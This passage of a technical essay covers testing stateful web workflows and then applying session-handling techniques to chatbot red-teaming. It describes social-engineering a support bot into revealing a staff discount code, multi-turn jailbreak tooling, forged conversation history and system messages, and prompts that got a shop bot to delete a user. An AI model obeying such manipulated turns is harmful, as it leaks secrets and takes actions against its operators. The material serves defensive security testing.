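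*Testing stateful web application workflows* (Veres-Szentkirályi, 2016), a paper for the training organisation SANS, shows the difference the rules make. Veres-Szentkirályi writes that most automated tools concentrate on one request "and maybe a redirection", and so miss flaws in functions that depend on earlier steps. To demonstrate this, he wrote an application with two functions and deliberately put a command injection flaw in each, meaning that text from the user becomes part of a command the server runs.

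The first function uses `ping`, a standard program that checks whether another computer responds. One form asks how many test packets to send, and the next asks for the computer's address. The server keeps the number in the session and takes the address from the request:

`system("ping -c $_SESSION[count] $_POST[host]");`

An attacker can add their own command after the address. But the server deletes the number from the session as soon as it runs the line, so a scanner that resends the address request with an attack in it gets the first form back, and the vulnerable line never runs. Resending the request that contains the number doesn't help either, because that request doesn't contain the address.

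The second function traces the route to another computer and has only one form. The form contains a nonce, which works like a per-request anti-forgery token, so the scanner has to copy a new nonce into each request.

Veres-Szentkirályi first ran Burp's Scanner on the two requests of the `ping` function without any rules. The Scanner missed the command injection and reported only a possible request forgery, which he considers a typical false alarm. For the second function, he recorded a macro that loaded the form and set up a rule to copy the nonce. Burp's documentation suggested that it could recognise the nonce by itself, but it hadn't, so he marked the location by hand. With the rule in place, the Scanner quickly found the flaw.

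He then did the same with free tools. Commix, a program that finds and exploits command injection, failed when run alone. He connected it to the application through mitmproxy, which can intercept and change requests like Burp's Proxy, and wrote a short Python script for mitmproxy. Before each request from Commix, the script loaded the form, read the nonce and put it in the request. Commix then found the flaw and let him run commands on the server. Commix itself needed no changes and did not manage the session.

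Both functions are tiny, and he built them to defeat a scanner that resends single requests, so the experiment doesn't show how common such flaws are on real sites. With the same attacks and the same oracle, Scanner missed this kind of flaw until a rule supplied the missing state, so the earlier failure came from the missing state rather than from the attacks or the oracle.

### Sequences in ZAP

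ZAP, the open-source scanner that Khalil tested alongside Burp, has many of the same features but organises them differently. According to the ZAP (2023) guide to authentication, a tester tells the tool how to log in, how the application handles sessions and how to recognise a request that isn't logged in. ZAP then logs in again whenever it needs to. It can also count how often this succeeds, so that an automated test fails visibly if the login stops working. Without this check, a scan could spend hours on the login page and report no flaws.

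ZAP keeps a list of common names for anti-forgery tokens. When it finds a field with one of these names, it records the value and the address of the page that issued it, so that the scanner can fetch a new token later. This takes less work than a Burp macro if the application's token name is already on the list; otherwise, the tester has to add it.

ZAP has an add-on that records a sequence of requests and scans it. The tester makes one sequence for each multi-step operation, such as a purchase. ZAP's *Sequence Add-on Changelog* dates the first version to April 2015, four years after Burp's macros. In January 2025 the developers reworked the scan and moved the add-on to beta status. The release also added two jobs that let a script import a sequence and scan it without the graphical interface (ZAP, 2025).

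The import starts from a HAR file, a common format for saving recorded browser traffic. According to ZAP's *Automation Framework Support*, the tool finds form values that later requests use and adds instructions to carry them forward. It can also add checks that each response has the expected status code and roughly the expected length. A tester could replay the insurance claim this way automatically each time the developers change the site, but the person who recorded the claim would still have to know which steps mattered.

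### What the tester has to know

A tester using either product's recordings still has to work out what an application's process is for. Skiba first tells testers to go through the whole form with valid data and find out where it branches, because people applying for health insurance may get different questions from people applying for car insurance. Each branch may need its own macro. For complicated cases, NetSPI's *Macros Demystified* advises testers to write down the addresses they need and, if it helps, to mark where each value first appears and where the application uses it. This is a fair amount of preparation for one field, and a tester with a week to examine a large application won't do it everywhere.

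Burp's session handling is also easy to misconfigure. If the tester forgets to limit a rule to one page, Burp runs the macros around every request to the site. In Skiba's example, a tester who asks for `robots.txt`, a plain text file, gets the form's summary page instead. Stuttard acknowledged in 2011 that realistic configurations are complex and that "mistakes are easily made". Burp now has a tracer that lists each action and how it changed the request, so the tester can at least see where a sequence went wrong.

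The login check depends on a piece of text that the tester has to choose well. ZAP works the same way, and its *Authentication Verification Strategies* lets the tester supply a pattern for logged-in pages, one for logged-out pages, or both. A logout link usually indicates a valid session, but it doesn't show whether the insurance claim is still in progress. If the server discarded a half-finished claim while the customer stayed logged in, the check would still pass. To check the claim too, the tester has to look for text that appears only on the right step of the form.

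Burp's fully automatic scans manage their own sessions. According to PortSwigger's documentation, they apply a session rule only if all its actions set a fixed cookie or parameter value or call an extension (an add-on program), so a rule with a macro has no effect. The setup for the insurance claim would work if the tester sent the step 3 request to Intruder, but not if they gave the Scanner the site's address and left it to run. This probably explains some of the disagreement about what web tools can do, since someone who has only run automatic scans wouldn't have seen a macro work.

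### Slower tests, often one at a time

Replaying the setup steps takes time. Webinspect, one of the scanners in the 2010 study, has a setting that reloads the form before every attack to get a new token. Micro Focus' *CSRF* warns that the setting makes scans significantly longer and tells users to leave it off for sites without such tokens.

Scanners normally save time by sending many requests in parallel, but replayed steps can interfere with each other. Suppose two copies of the insurance test share a session, and the server stores only the latest token. The first copy reaches step 3 and receives its token. Before it can submit the description, the second copy starts a new claim, which causes the server to replace the token. The first copy then fails for a reason unrelated to the description. Separate sessions would avoid this, but Burp's tools share a cookie jar.

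The simplest remedy is to run one test at a time. James (2022) says in *Intro to Web App Security Testing* that this may be necessary when macros fetch anti-forgery tokens. In *Single thread possibility*, Andrej (2018) had already asked for single-threaded scans because of complex sessions and one-time tokens, and found that they also made session problems easier to debug. At the time, Burp ran slightly more threads than the user's limit on simultaneous requests. PortSwigger changed this within a day so that a limit of one request meant one thread.

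ZAP used to limit its scanner to a single thread when it handled anti-forgery tokens. It no longer does, but ZAP's *Options Active Scan screen* strongly recommends checking that the tokens are still correct if the scan uses more than one thread.

Even a short sequence can add considerable delay. PortSwigger's *Lab* exercise on guessing a four-digit login code uses a macro to send three requests before each guess and limits Intruder to one request at a time. In a forum thread about the exercise, Andrew (2020), a user in Australia with a slow connection to the server, said the three requests took about four seconds and estimated that trying every code would take around ten hours.

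## How testers look for steps that can be skipped, repeated or reordered

A macro brings an application to the step under test by following the process in the order its designers intended. Testers looking for a workflow bypass start from the same recording and break that order. They might send the last request of a purchase without the payment before it, or send the payment twice. Each request can be one that the site's own pages would produce, and the flaw is that the server accepts it at the wrong point in the process.

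### The written method

OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide* (WSTG) lists ten tests for business logic, including one for getting around a workflow (WSTG-BUSL-06) and one for limits on how often someone can use a function. An archived edition of the workflow test, *Testing for the Circumvention of Work Flows (OTG-BUSLOGIC-006)*, tells testers to read the project's documentation and explore the application for steps they can skip or take out of order. For each one, they write a misuse case, which describes how someone might abuse the process, and then try it.

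The current text, OWASP's *Testing for the Circumvention of Work Flows* (2026), adds a more definite procedure:

1. Find the processes that take several steps, and work out what each step does.
2. Record the request for each step, and note any values that hold a state or status.
3. Send a later request without completing the steps before it.
4. Replay requests, or send them in a different order.
5. Change the state or status values to ones that are invalid, belong to a later stage or need more permission than the user has.
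6. Check whether the server itself enforces the order.

Testers can also leave the order of the steps unchanged and edit the value that records a customer's progress. If a hidden field contains `status=unpaid`, a tester would change it to `status=paid` and see whether the server accepts it. This can work because some applications rely on values from the browser to track that progress.

OWASP also describes two flaws that someone could exploit using only the site's normal features. In the first, a customer starts a purchase, receives loyalty points for it and then cancels, but keeps the points. To find this flaw, a tester has to check the points balance after the cancellation, since the cancellation itself may work correctly. In the second, a discussion board checks new posts for banned words but doesn't check edits, so a user can post something harmless and then add the banned words by editing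 it.

OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard* turns the same idea into a requirement for developers. In version 5.0.0, V2.3.1 requires an application to process a user's steps "in the expected sequential step order and without skipping steps". The steps must all come from the same user, so one customer's payment can't complete another's order. V2.3.3 adds that an operation must either succeed as a whole or return to the previous correct state, which would rule out the leftover loyalty points. *Business Logic Security*, a chapter from an older edition of the standard, has almost the same wording for the rule about order and makes it compulsory at all three of the standard's levels.

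MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, also lists this weakness in its catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry, *CWE-841*, covers products that require a user or another program to perform a series of actions but don't enforce the order. Products that perform their own actions in the wrong order have a separate entry. MITRE gives the example of a file server that expects a username, then a password, then a file request. If the server accepts the password and the file request without a username, it may still send the file.

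MITRE's list of real cases includes file servers that let people list or fetch files before logging in, and one that crashed when a client asked for the next search result without having asked for the first. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, which lists reported vulnerabilities by type, includes a more recent case. Sunshine, a program for streaming games from one's own computer, didn't check the order of requests when it paired with a new device. This potentially let an attacker take over someone else's pairing attempt without logging in. The developers fixed it in 2025.

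Books and consultancies treat this kind of testing as routine, at least for online shops. Packt's *Testing for the circumvention of workflows*, from a handbook on Burp, tells testers to make sure that nobody can pay before the server has checked the basket, because an attacker could otherwise change the price or quantity. The security consultancy NCC Group lists basket manipulation, stacked vouchers and refund abuse in its catalogue of problems with financial web applications. These sources suggest that web testers have ways to test a sequence of steps, but they don't show how often testers find time to do so.

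### An order that nobody paid for

In one PortSwigger exercise, the tester has a shop account with some store credit and must obtain a leather jacket. The published solution begins with an ordinary purchase of an item the credit covers. Burp's Proxy records the browser placing the order with `POST /cart/checkout`. The server then redirects the browser to a confirmation page, which the browser loads with `GET /cart/order-confirmation?order-confirmation=true`.

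The tester copies the confirmation request into Repeater, puts the jacket in the basket and sends the copied request again. The order goes through, and the server takes nothing from the store credit.

The developer assumed that a browser would request the confirmation page only after a successful checkout. The server therefore completes an order whenever someone loads that page, without checking whether the customer has paid for what is in the basket now. The request also contains no order number, so nothing ties it to the earlier purchase.

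A confirmation page alone would be weak evidence of a flaw, because a site could show one for an order that doesn't exist. The page would probably also look much the same as it did after the honest purchase, so the tester has to check that the order is complete and that the balance hasn't changed.

### A login with one request missing

In another PortSwigger exercise, users who have entered their password must choose a role before they reach the home page. The tester finds an administration page at `/admin` but can't open it directly from the role selection page. That failure doesn't prove that the site enforces the order.

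In the solution, the tester logs in again while the Proxy holds each request until the tester releases it. The tester releases `POST /login`, which submits the username and password, but drops the browser's next request, `GET /role-selector`, so it never reaches the server. When the tester goes to the home page instead, the site treats the account as an administrator's.

Here the developer assumed that everyone who logs in will load the role selection page. The server should have refused every other page until the user had chosen a role, and an account without a role shouldn't have had any special privileges. The failed attempt to open `/admin` suggests that loading the selection page changes the session, perhaps by removing a default role set at login. If so, loading the page is itself a step in the workflow, even though a GET request normally only fetches something. A tester who recorded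 only the submitted forms would have missed it.

The evidence is stronger than in the jacket exercise because the tester finishes by deleting another user's account, which an ordinary user shouldn't be able to do. On a client's site, a careful tester would ask for a spare account to delete.

### Ten ways through a four-step checkout

PortSwigger's solutions each use one broken sequence, and someone had already worked out which one. A tester facing an unfamiliar site can generate the sequences systematically. Suppose a shop sells a kettle for £30 and charges £5 for delivery per order. Its checkout has four steps:

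1. The customer puts the kettle in the basket.
2. The customer gives an address, and the server adds the delivery charge.
3. The server charges the customer's card.
4. The customer confirms, and the server releases the order to the warehouse.

In this example, the server should refuse any step whose earlier steps are missing, and a refused step should change nothing. The tester starts each sequence with an empty basket in a new session and carries on after a refusal. The last column shows what a correct shop's database would contain at the end of the sequence.

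| Test | Steps sent | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the basket | 2, 3, 4 | No charge, nothing released |
| Skip the address | 1, 3, 4 | Kettle still in the basket, no charge, nothing released |
| Skip the payment | 1, 2, 4 | Unpaid order for £35, nothing released |
| Repeat the basket | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | One charge of £65, two kettles released |
| Repeat the address | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | One charge of £35, one kettle released |
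| Repeat the payment | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | One charge of £35, one kettle released |
| Repeat the confirmation | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | One charge of £35, one kettle released |
| Address before basket | 2, 1, 3, 4 | Either a normal order for £35, or no charge and nothing released |
| Payment before address | 1, 3, 2, 4 | Unpaid order for £35, nothing released |
| Confirmation before payment | 1, 2, 4, 3 | Paid order for £35 awaiting confirmation, nothing released |

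Accepting a repeated step is not always a flaw. A customer who adds the kettle twice has asked for two kettles, and the flaw would be releasing both for the price of one. Giving the address first may also be harmless, so that row has two correct results. A shop that remembers addresses could reasonably allow this order, as long as it still adds the £5.

Submitting the payment (step 3) before the address (step 2) could reveal a smaller error. A faulty shop might charge £30, add £5 for delivery once it has the address, and then release the £35 order without collecting the extra £5, even though the confirmation page looks normal.

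The last sequence can hide a flaw if the tester checks only the final result. Suppose the shop wrongly releases the kettle at step 4, then charges the card when the tester goes back to step 3. The order ends up paid and released, as it would after a normal purchase. The skipped-payment test would reveal the flaw because it ends after the confirmation, when the shop has released the kettle without payment.

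For a process with *n* steps, this method gives *n* − 1 skips, *n* repeats and *n* − 1 swaps, or 3*n* − 2 sequences. That makes 10 for the checkout and 13 for the five-page insurance claim described earlier. Trying every order would soon become impractical, since five steps have 120 possible orders even without skips or repeats.

The short list misses some sequences, such as any that skips two steps. It also starts each test in a new session, which can hide a flaw like the one in the jacket exercise. A shop might check only that the session contains a payment, not what the payment was for. It would then pass all three skip tests in a new session, but a customer who had already bought one kettle could confirm a second without paying. A tester should therefore repeat the skip tests after a completed purchase.

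The list also excludes skipping the confirmation, because abandoning a checkout is normal behaviour. A tester would instead check whether the shop withdraws anything it has already granted, such as the loyalty points in OWASP's example, and refunds the card if the customer cancels.

Testers also need to check why the server refused a request. If they send step 4 with a stale anti-forgery token, the server will refuse it even if it doesn't check the order of the steps. Testers should first run the normal sequence to make sure that the recording works, then get a fresh token for each request where possible. If only the response to step 3 issues the token for step 4, they can try a token from an earlier purchase, which fits OWASP's advice to try reusing identifiers across steps.

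An outside tester usually can't open the shop's database and has to rely on the order history, the account balance and records of test payments. It helps if the client agrees to look up the orders in its own systems. The client also needs to know about the tests in advance, or the warehouse may ship the test orders.

Honest customers produce some of these sequences by accident when they double-click a button or go back a page. In an archived note on the same weakness, OWASP suggests that web frameworks, the ready-made code developers use to build sites, should detect unexpected use of the back button, repeated submissions and steps out of order. Developers using such a framework would have fewer chances to make mistakes, but they would still have to specify the correct order.

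### Requests that overlap in time

In all ten sequences, the server finishes one request before it starts the next. A race condition is a flaw that appears when requests overlap and the result depends on which part of the work happens first. OWASP's current workflow test includes cases where an attacker runs dependent actions in parallel to get around checks on their order.

Suppose a customer has a gift card worth £20 and sends the request to use it twice. A simple server would read the balance, take £20 off the order and write the new balance. If the requests arrive one after the other, the second finds a balance of zero and fails. If they arrive together, the work can happen in this order:

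| Moment | Request A | Request B | Balance on the card | Discount so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads £20 | | £20 | £0 |
| 2 | | Reads £20 | £20 | £0 |
| 3 | Applies £20 and writes £0 | | £0 | £20 |
| 4 | | Applies £20 and writes £0 | £0 | £40 |

An ordinary repeat test would send the same requests but miss the flaw. The usual remedy is a lock, which makes request B wait until request A has finished with the card. OWASP's verification standard requires locks on things in limited supply, such as theatre seats and delivery slots, so that two people can't book the same one.

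Steps can also overlap. PortSwigger has an exercise in which a race condition in the purchasing process lets a tester buy things for an unintended price. In the solution, the tester first buys a gift card to see how the process works, then considers whether they can get around the shop's restrictions on what a customer may order. Such a flaw could arise if the server handles the single step of payment in at least two parts, first checking that the customer's credit covers the basket and then creating an order from whatever the basket contains. If a request to add a jacket arrives between the check and the order, the order includes a jacket that the server never checked.

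Testers normally run macros one at a time to prevent interference, but when testing for races they try to cause it. They have little control over it because network delays vary. One successful race is clear evidence of a flaw, but fifty failed attempts are much weaker evidence that the shop is safe, because the gap may last only a few thousandths of a second.

### Why people still do most of this work

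OWASP's *Testing for business logic*, an archived chapter of the testing guide, says that automating business logic abuse cases "is not possible and remains a manual art". The 2026 workflow test is less absolute but still calls for careful manual misuse cases based on the application's requirements.

The older statement is too strong if it refers to sending the requests. Once someone has written the checkout table, a short script could run all ten sequences every night and compare the results with the last column. Burp can also automate repetition. In another PortSwigger exercise, the tester records a macro that buys a gift card, reads its code from the confirmation page and redeems it. Running the macro 412 times, one request at a time, builds up enough store credit to buy the jacket. The automation is simple, but a person first has to notice that each round leaves the customer with more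 credit.

The last column of the table is much harder for software to fill in, because the correct result depends on the shop, as it did with WackoPicko's reusable coupon. MITRE similarly says that business logic errors in general are hard to find automatically because they "typically involve legitimate use of the application's functionality". The requests contain no strange characters, and the server may return no error that a scanner could recognise.

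Often nobody has written the rule down. PortSwigger's *Business logic vulnerabilities* traces these flaws to developers' mistaken assumptions about how people will use an application. Developers don't usually document assumptions they haven't noticed making. The specification for the login exercise might well have included the step where users choose a role after entering their password, but it probably didn't cover what should happen if the browser never loads the role-selection page.

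OWASP's archived chapter advises outside testers to use common sense and ask the business which operations it intends to allow. For a complicated application, it recommends that the client walk the tester through the process before testing begins. A tester can find out by phone whether customers may combine two gift cards, but someone would have to put that rule into a form a scanner could use.

OWASP's verification standard requires developers to document the limits that their business rules impose, both on each user and across the whole application. This would help testers, but it is a level 2 requirement, whereas enforcing the order of steps is level 1. A developer who aims only for level 1 therefore doesn't have to write down the limits that a tester would check.

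A few rules apply so widely that a tool could assume them. Most shops don't want to send goods without payment, although some accept cash on delivery or offer free trials. A tool could flag every unpaid order and leave a person to dismiss the exceptions. According to MITRE's entry on workflow weaknesses, static analysis can also find some of these weaknesses by examining code without running it. In one of MITRE's examples, a file server checks for a login before it sends a file but not before it lists a directory. A program might detect that inconsistency without being told what the server is for. Researchers were already working on automated detection when OWASP wrote its archived chapter, which lists *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* among its references.

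Testers still don't have a settled vocabulary for these flaws. MITRE notes that researchers have done too little work on classifying business logic flaws, even though attackers often exploit them. In June 2025, the trade publication SecurityBrief UK reported on a new OWASP list, the Business Logic Abuse Top 10, which includes a class called "Sequential State Bypass". A shared name makes it easier to compare findings from different sites. A tool could also use the list to decide which sequences to try, but it would still need a description of what each shop allows.

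OWASP's archived chapter also predates language models that can read a shop's terms and conditions. A tool built on one could plausibly infer that a discount applies once per customer and add that rule to the table. It would have more trouble with the role selection page, where the missing rule concerned something the developers hadn't expected anyone to do.

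## Carrying session handling over to chatbots

Before testers can skip or repeat a step, their tools have to keep a session open and bring the application to the point where the test begins. Testing a chatbot requires the same preparation if the attack depends on earlier messages. PortSwigger designed Burp's macros and login checks for pages and forms, but both have fairly direct counterparts in a chat.

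| Web technique | Counterpart on a chatbot | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Log in again when the session ends | The same login, if the chatbot requires one | Unchanged |
| Fetch a fresh token | Renew a short-lived access token | Unchanged |
| Copy the session identifier into each request | Copy the conversation ID into each message | Unchanged over ordinary HTTP, but WebSockets need an adapter |
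| Replay setup steps before the test | Send setup turns before the test message | Works if the bot's replies don't change what the customer has to say next |
| Finish the process after the test | Send follow-up turns after the test message | Works under the same condition |
| Check a later page for the effect | Read a later reply | Easy to fetch, often harder to judge |

The login and the access token belong to the website around the chatbot, so handling them hardly differs from ordinary web testing. Walton (2026), in *LLMHaxor Update*, writes from experience as a penetration tester that testing AI features still involves the usual web tasks of maintaining sessions, obtaining tokens and noticing when they expire. Some products automate part of this work. According to Palo Alto Networks' *REST API or Streaming or WebSocket Connection Method*, the company's AI Red Teaming product renews tokens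 issued under OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving programs limited access.

Burp's login check looks for a piece of text on a page, but a chatbot might tell customers that they are logged in when they aren't, so it is safer to check the account page or the status code of the response. Promptfoo is a tool that sends test prompts to language models and applications. *HTTP/HTTPS API*, part of its manual, says that the tool accepts every status code by default. Unless the tester restricts the codes, an error message after an expired login could count as the chatbot's reply.

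Testers can also try one customer's conversation ID with another customer's login. This is the same test as submitting one user's anti-forgery token in another's session, and a chatbot that fails it may show one customer's conversation to another.

### Five requests to a support bot

Suppose a shop has a support bot that stores conversations on the server. The bot's instructions contain a staff discount code, `STAFF30`, and forbid the bot to give it to customers. A tester wants to know whether a customer can get the code by claiming to work for the shop. The harness is already logged in and sends five requests:

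| Request | What the harness sends | What it takes from the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open a conversation | The login cookie | The conversation ID, `c-7f31` |
| 2. First setup turn | The cookie, the ID and a complaint that a new kettle leaks | The reply, for the log |
| 3. Second setup turn | The cookie, the ID and the order number | The reply, for the log |
| 4. Test message | The cookie, the ID and a claim to work in the shop's Leeds branch, with a request for staff terms from now on | The reply, for the log |
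| 5. Follow-up turn | The cookie, the ID and a question about which discount codes apply to a replacement | The reply, which the harness searches for `STAFF30` |

The bot may thank the customer after request 4 whether or not it has accepted the claim, so the tester can't tell until the next turn, when the bot either gives out the code or doesn't. A harness that judged only the immediate reply would miss the flaw, much as Webinspect missed the picture comment flaw on WackoPicko. The tester should also run the conversation without request 4, because the bot may give the code to anyone who asks, which is a simpler flaw.

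Burp's session features can reproduce this test. Requests 1 to 3 form the macro that runs before request 4, the request being tested. Request 5 is the post-request macro, and Burp passes the response to request 5 back to Intruder. If the 2017 limit on post-request macros still applies, the conversation ID has to be in a cookie or in the response to request 4.

The harness needs a new conversation for each test message. On the insurance form, each new description started a new claim, but here the claim about the Leeds branch stays in the conversation and could affect every later test. For 200 test messages, the harness therefore sends 1,000 requests and waits for 800 replies from the model.

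Separate conversations avoid the interference that Burp's shared cookie jar can cause between parallel tests. Promptfoo keeps each extracted session ID within its own conversation, so several tests can run at once unless the shop allows only one open conversation per login.

Automatic retries can duplicate messages in a stored conversation. By default, Promptfoo retries a request up to four times after a network failure or server error. If the server received the test message but the reply got lost, the retry would probably add the message again. The bot would then answer a customer who had made the claim twice, and the harness might not record the duplicate.

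### When the client resends the history

If the server stores nothing, there is no request 1 and no ID to copy. The harness resends its own transcript each time, which grows from one message at the first setup turn to seven at the follow-up. The harness also has to label each message with the role name that the model uses. For example, Palo Alto Networks notes that the model's replies have the role "assistant" for OpenAI's models and "model" for Google's Gemini.

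This design lets some tests run with fewer requests. A web tester who wants to return to step 3 usually has to replay steps 1 and 2, but here the harness can save the two setup turns once and put them at the start of every test. The 200 tests then take 402 requests, two for the setup and two for each test. Every test also starts from the same words, whereas replayed setup turns may get different replies.

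When the bot refuses a message, the harness can also return to an earlier point in the transcript and try something else. Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy* describes this for several kinds of jailbreak that use a series of messages to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Promptfoo disables this backtracking when the target stores the conversation, according to its *Goblin Multi-turn Strategy*, presumably because it can't delete the refusal from the server's record. A harness could still open a new conversation and repeat the turns before the refusal, though this takes more requests. With OpenAI's reply IDs, it could continue from an earlier reply instead.

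Testers can also alter the conversation history that a browser sends back to a chatbot, just as they would change a hidden form value on an ordinary website to see whether the server accepts it. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), a study of chatbot plugins from outside suppliers, found eight plugins that send the whole history from the visitor's browser. About 8,000 websites used them. None of the eight checked that the history was genuine, so an attacker could invent earlier messages. Seven accepted both invented replies from the bot and invented system messages, which normally carry the site owner's instructions. The plugins' administration pages gave the owner no sign that anyone had tried this.

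Made-up conversation history doesn't suit every test, though. If the shop's server holds the transcript, a customer can't edit it, so a harness that calls the model directly with made-up turns may find a weakness that no customer could reach. To test that bot fairly, the harness has to send the setup turns through the chat interface that customers use.

Choosing the wrong design can spoil a test without causing an obvious error. Palo Alto Networks' *n8n and AI Red Teaming Integration* gives examples from n8n, a platform for building automated workflows and agents. An n8n agent doesn't return a session ID, so the testing product creates one for each conversation and sends it with every message. A memory component in the workflow uses this ID to find the earlier turns. If the product resent the history as well, the agent would receive those turns twice. If the workflow has no memory component,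 the agent treats each message as the start of a new conversation, so a multi-turn attack becomes a series of separate messages.

If one setting is wrong, n8n replies "Workflow was started" instead of waiting for the model, and the testing product then scores every attack on that fixed reply. Before a scan, testers can catch both this error and a bot that doesn't remember earlier turns by giving the bot a made-up word in one turn and asking for it in the next.

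### What four products document

Rapid7's web application scanner has the feature closest to an ordinary macro. According to Rapid7's guide *Scan LLMs for Vulnerabilities*, testers record themselves opening the chatbot, completing any setup and typing `R7-PROMPT` into the message box. The scanner later repeats these actions, replacing the marker with its attack prompts. Testers can also identify the message box, the send button and the part of the page where replies appear. The guide doesn't mention turns after the tested message, so the feature as documented would not reach request 5 in the support-bot example.

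Promptfoo's *Browser Provider* describes a similar list of browser actions with a placeholder for the prompt. The provider can also connect to a Chrome window where the tester has already logged in. Burp's option to pause for a manual login serves the same purpose.

Invicti, another maker of web scanners, claims more automation. According to its guide *LLM-based app vulnerability testing*, the LLM Security scan profile finds chatbots automatically, sets up sessions, detects whether a bot can handle several turns and preserves the history for complex attacks. For some flaws, the scanner can check whether an attack worked without relying on the bot's wording. To check whether an attack made the application run a command, for instance, it looks for a connection from the application to a separate Invicti service. The guide doesn't explain how the scanner chooses its next message or how many turns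 it normally sends.

Palo Alto Networks' product supports both designs, with multi-turn attacks off by default. Its code for creating a session runs on the first turn even when multi-turn attacks are off, so a log entry for a new session isn't evidence that the product tested a conversation. The product supports neither sessions nor multi-turn attacks for chatbots connected by WebSocket.

Promptfoo's `stateful` setting controls this choice. Promptfoo's *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy* explains that the default, `false`, resends the history, while `true` relies on the target to store it. A tester who keeps the default for a bot with its own memory risks the same duplication as on n8n. Promptfoo's *Red teaming a Chatbase Chatbot* gives a configuration much like the support-bot example for Chatbase, a service that companies use to add support bots to their websites. The configuration creates a conversation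 ID for each test and sets `stateful: true` for three kinds of multi-turn attack.

These are all the vendors' own descriptions, and none of the guides cites an independent test of its product. They are good evidence that both web scanners and newer AI testing tools have features for conversations, but not evidence that those features find many flaws. The scanners in the 2010 study also had features for logging in and recording a user's steps, and all eleven still missed half the flaws on WackoPicko.

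The features also don't remove the work of setting up a session. LatticeFlow AI's *AWS Bedrock*, a tutorial on connecting one company's evaluation software to an Amazon agent service, says that calling the agent once is easy and that the hard part is making several turns work. The agent keeps each session's state in a small virtual machine, so the connecting code has to send every turn to the right machine.

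### Prompt lists in Burp Intruder

Promptfoo also publishes a guide, *Finding LLM Jailbreaks with Burp Suite*, that fits the complaint about single requests. The tester generates a list of attack prompts and exports it to a file. The tester then captures one request to the chatbot in Burp, marks the message as the field to change, and loads the file into Intruder, which sends each prompt as a separate payload.

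The guide has no step for managing a conversation, so the result depends on which request the tester captured. If the request contains a conversation ID, all the prompts go into one conversation, and each follows the earlier prompts and any refusals. If it contains a transcript, every prompt follows the same captured exchange. Either way, the list of prompts is fixed before the attack begins, so no prompt can build on the bot's reply to the previous one.

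PortSwigger's *AI Prompt Fuzzer*, a page for a Burp extension by Mohamed Idris, describes the same basic method. The extension sends each prompt from a list in a separate request and flags responses that contain specified keywords. This is a sensible test for a bot that answers each question independently, and it takes little effort. But it can't reveal the support bot's weakness, because no single message in the example produces the discount code.

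Burp may be able to do better than either method. Intruder can run macros, so a tester could add the setup turns and the follow-up turn from the support-bot example to an exported list. But someone who only follows the guide will test one message at a time.

Even in a prepared list, one prompt can depend on another. *Hunting AI Application Vulnerabilities With Burp* (2025), by the security company Mindgard, tests a practice shop whose support chatbot can run database commands. Of the five prompts in its list, the first asks what the bot has access to, the fourth tells it to run any database command "from now on", and the fifth asks it to write a command that deletes a user. The fourth does little unless a later prompt is sent in the same conversation. The test eventually deleted the user, but Mindgard says it wrote the prompts knowing how the shop was vulnerable. On an unfamiliar site, it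 would start with general questions and add more specific prompts over several runs, so a person would have to read the replies and decide what to send next.

### Streamed replies and WebSockets

Intruder is designed for one complete response to each request. Many chatbots instead send a reply in pieces as the model generates it. Some use server-sent events, where the server keeps one HTTP response open and adds to it. Others use a WebSocket, a connection that starts as an HTTP request and then stays open so either side can send messages at any time.

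*SocketSleuth* (Ward, 2023) introduced a Burp extension, partly because Burp's WebSocket features lagged behind its HTTP tools, particularly Intruder. PortSwigger's *Professional / Community 2024.5* (2024) reports that Burp's scanner could now explore sites that rely on WebSockets but didn't scan the WebSocket traffic itself. The scanner could therefore visit every page of a shop without testing its chatbot, if the chatbot communicated over WebSockets.

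Testers had the same problem when they began testing language models. Walton (2025), in *Getting Started Using LLMs in Application Testing With an MVP*, calls streaming a major limitation of using Intruder, because many chat applications send replies over WebSockets or across several HTTP exchanges. About two weeks later, Mindgard had to use its own WebSocket extension to test the practice shop.

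PortSwigger's *WebSocket Turbo Intruder* shows that simply translating between HTTP and WebSockets isn't enough, because one outgoing message can bring several incoming ones. In its example, a practice chat page, each message triggers three. A chatbot might send a typing notice, several parts of a reply and a suggested next question. The extension lets the tester filter out the irrelevant messages. It can also act as a small local web server that accepts an HTTP request, passes the body to the chatbot over a WebSocket and returns the relevant reply. This lets a scanner that supports only HTTP test the bot.

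Most streamed chatbots need this adapter, and other developers have built similar ones. By September 2026, Walton found that chat features had increasingly standardised on WebSockets, and added a proxy to his extension that presents their replies to Intruder as HTTP. TrustedSec's *MCP in Burp Suite* describes a bridge for servers that give models access to tools. The bridge uses identifiers in the messages to match each response to its request, which is more reliable than assuming that the next message is the answer.

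Server-sent events are easier because they are still HTTP. PortSwigger's *Professional / Community 2025.8* made Burp recognise them automatically, so testers no longer had to list the addresses that use them. The harness still has to join the pieces before it searches them, or it would miss the discount code if one piece ended in `STA` and the next began with `FF30`. Promptfoo generally advises against testing through a streaming interface, partly because the formats vary and the tool waits for the whole reply before scoring it anyway. That is reasonable if the application offers both streaming and non-streaming responses, but an outside tester often has only the kind the chat page uses.

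### When the next message depends on the last reply

Once an adapter delivers the reply to the harness, a recorded macro can copy a conversation ID from it because the ID appears in a known place, but the macro can't read a question and answer it. In the support-bot example, the bot might respond to the order number by asking whether the customer wants a repair or a refund. The macro would still send the recorded claim about the Leeds branch, and the conversation would continue but no longer follow the tester's plan.

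Web forms branch too, but a form usually shows its choices as separate buttons or fields, and a tester can record a macro for each route. A chatbot can ask the same question in many ways, or ask for something that never came up during the recording. Testers can reduce this problem by writing the setup turns carefully. For example, the customer could give the order number, describe the fault and ask for a replacement in the first message, so the bot has less to ask.

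Promptfoo can answer the remaining questions with a feature it calls unblocking. If the target asks which industry the customer works in, for example, the tool gives an answer such as "healthcare" and continues the attack. The feature is off by default because it needs extra calls to a model. Promptfoo recommends it for customer service bots that require context. With these bots, a tester who keeps the default may find that many conversations stall at the bot's first question.

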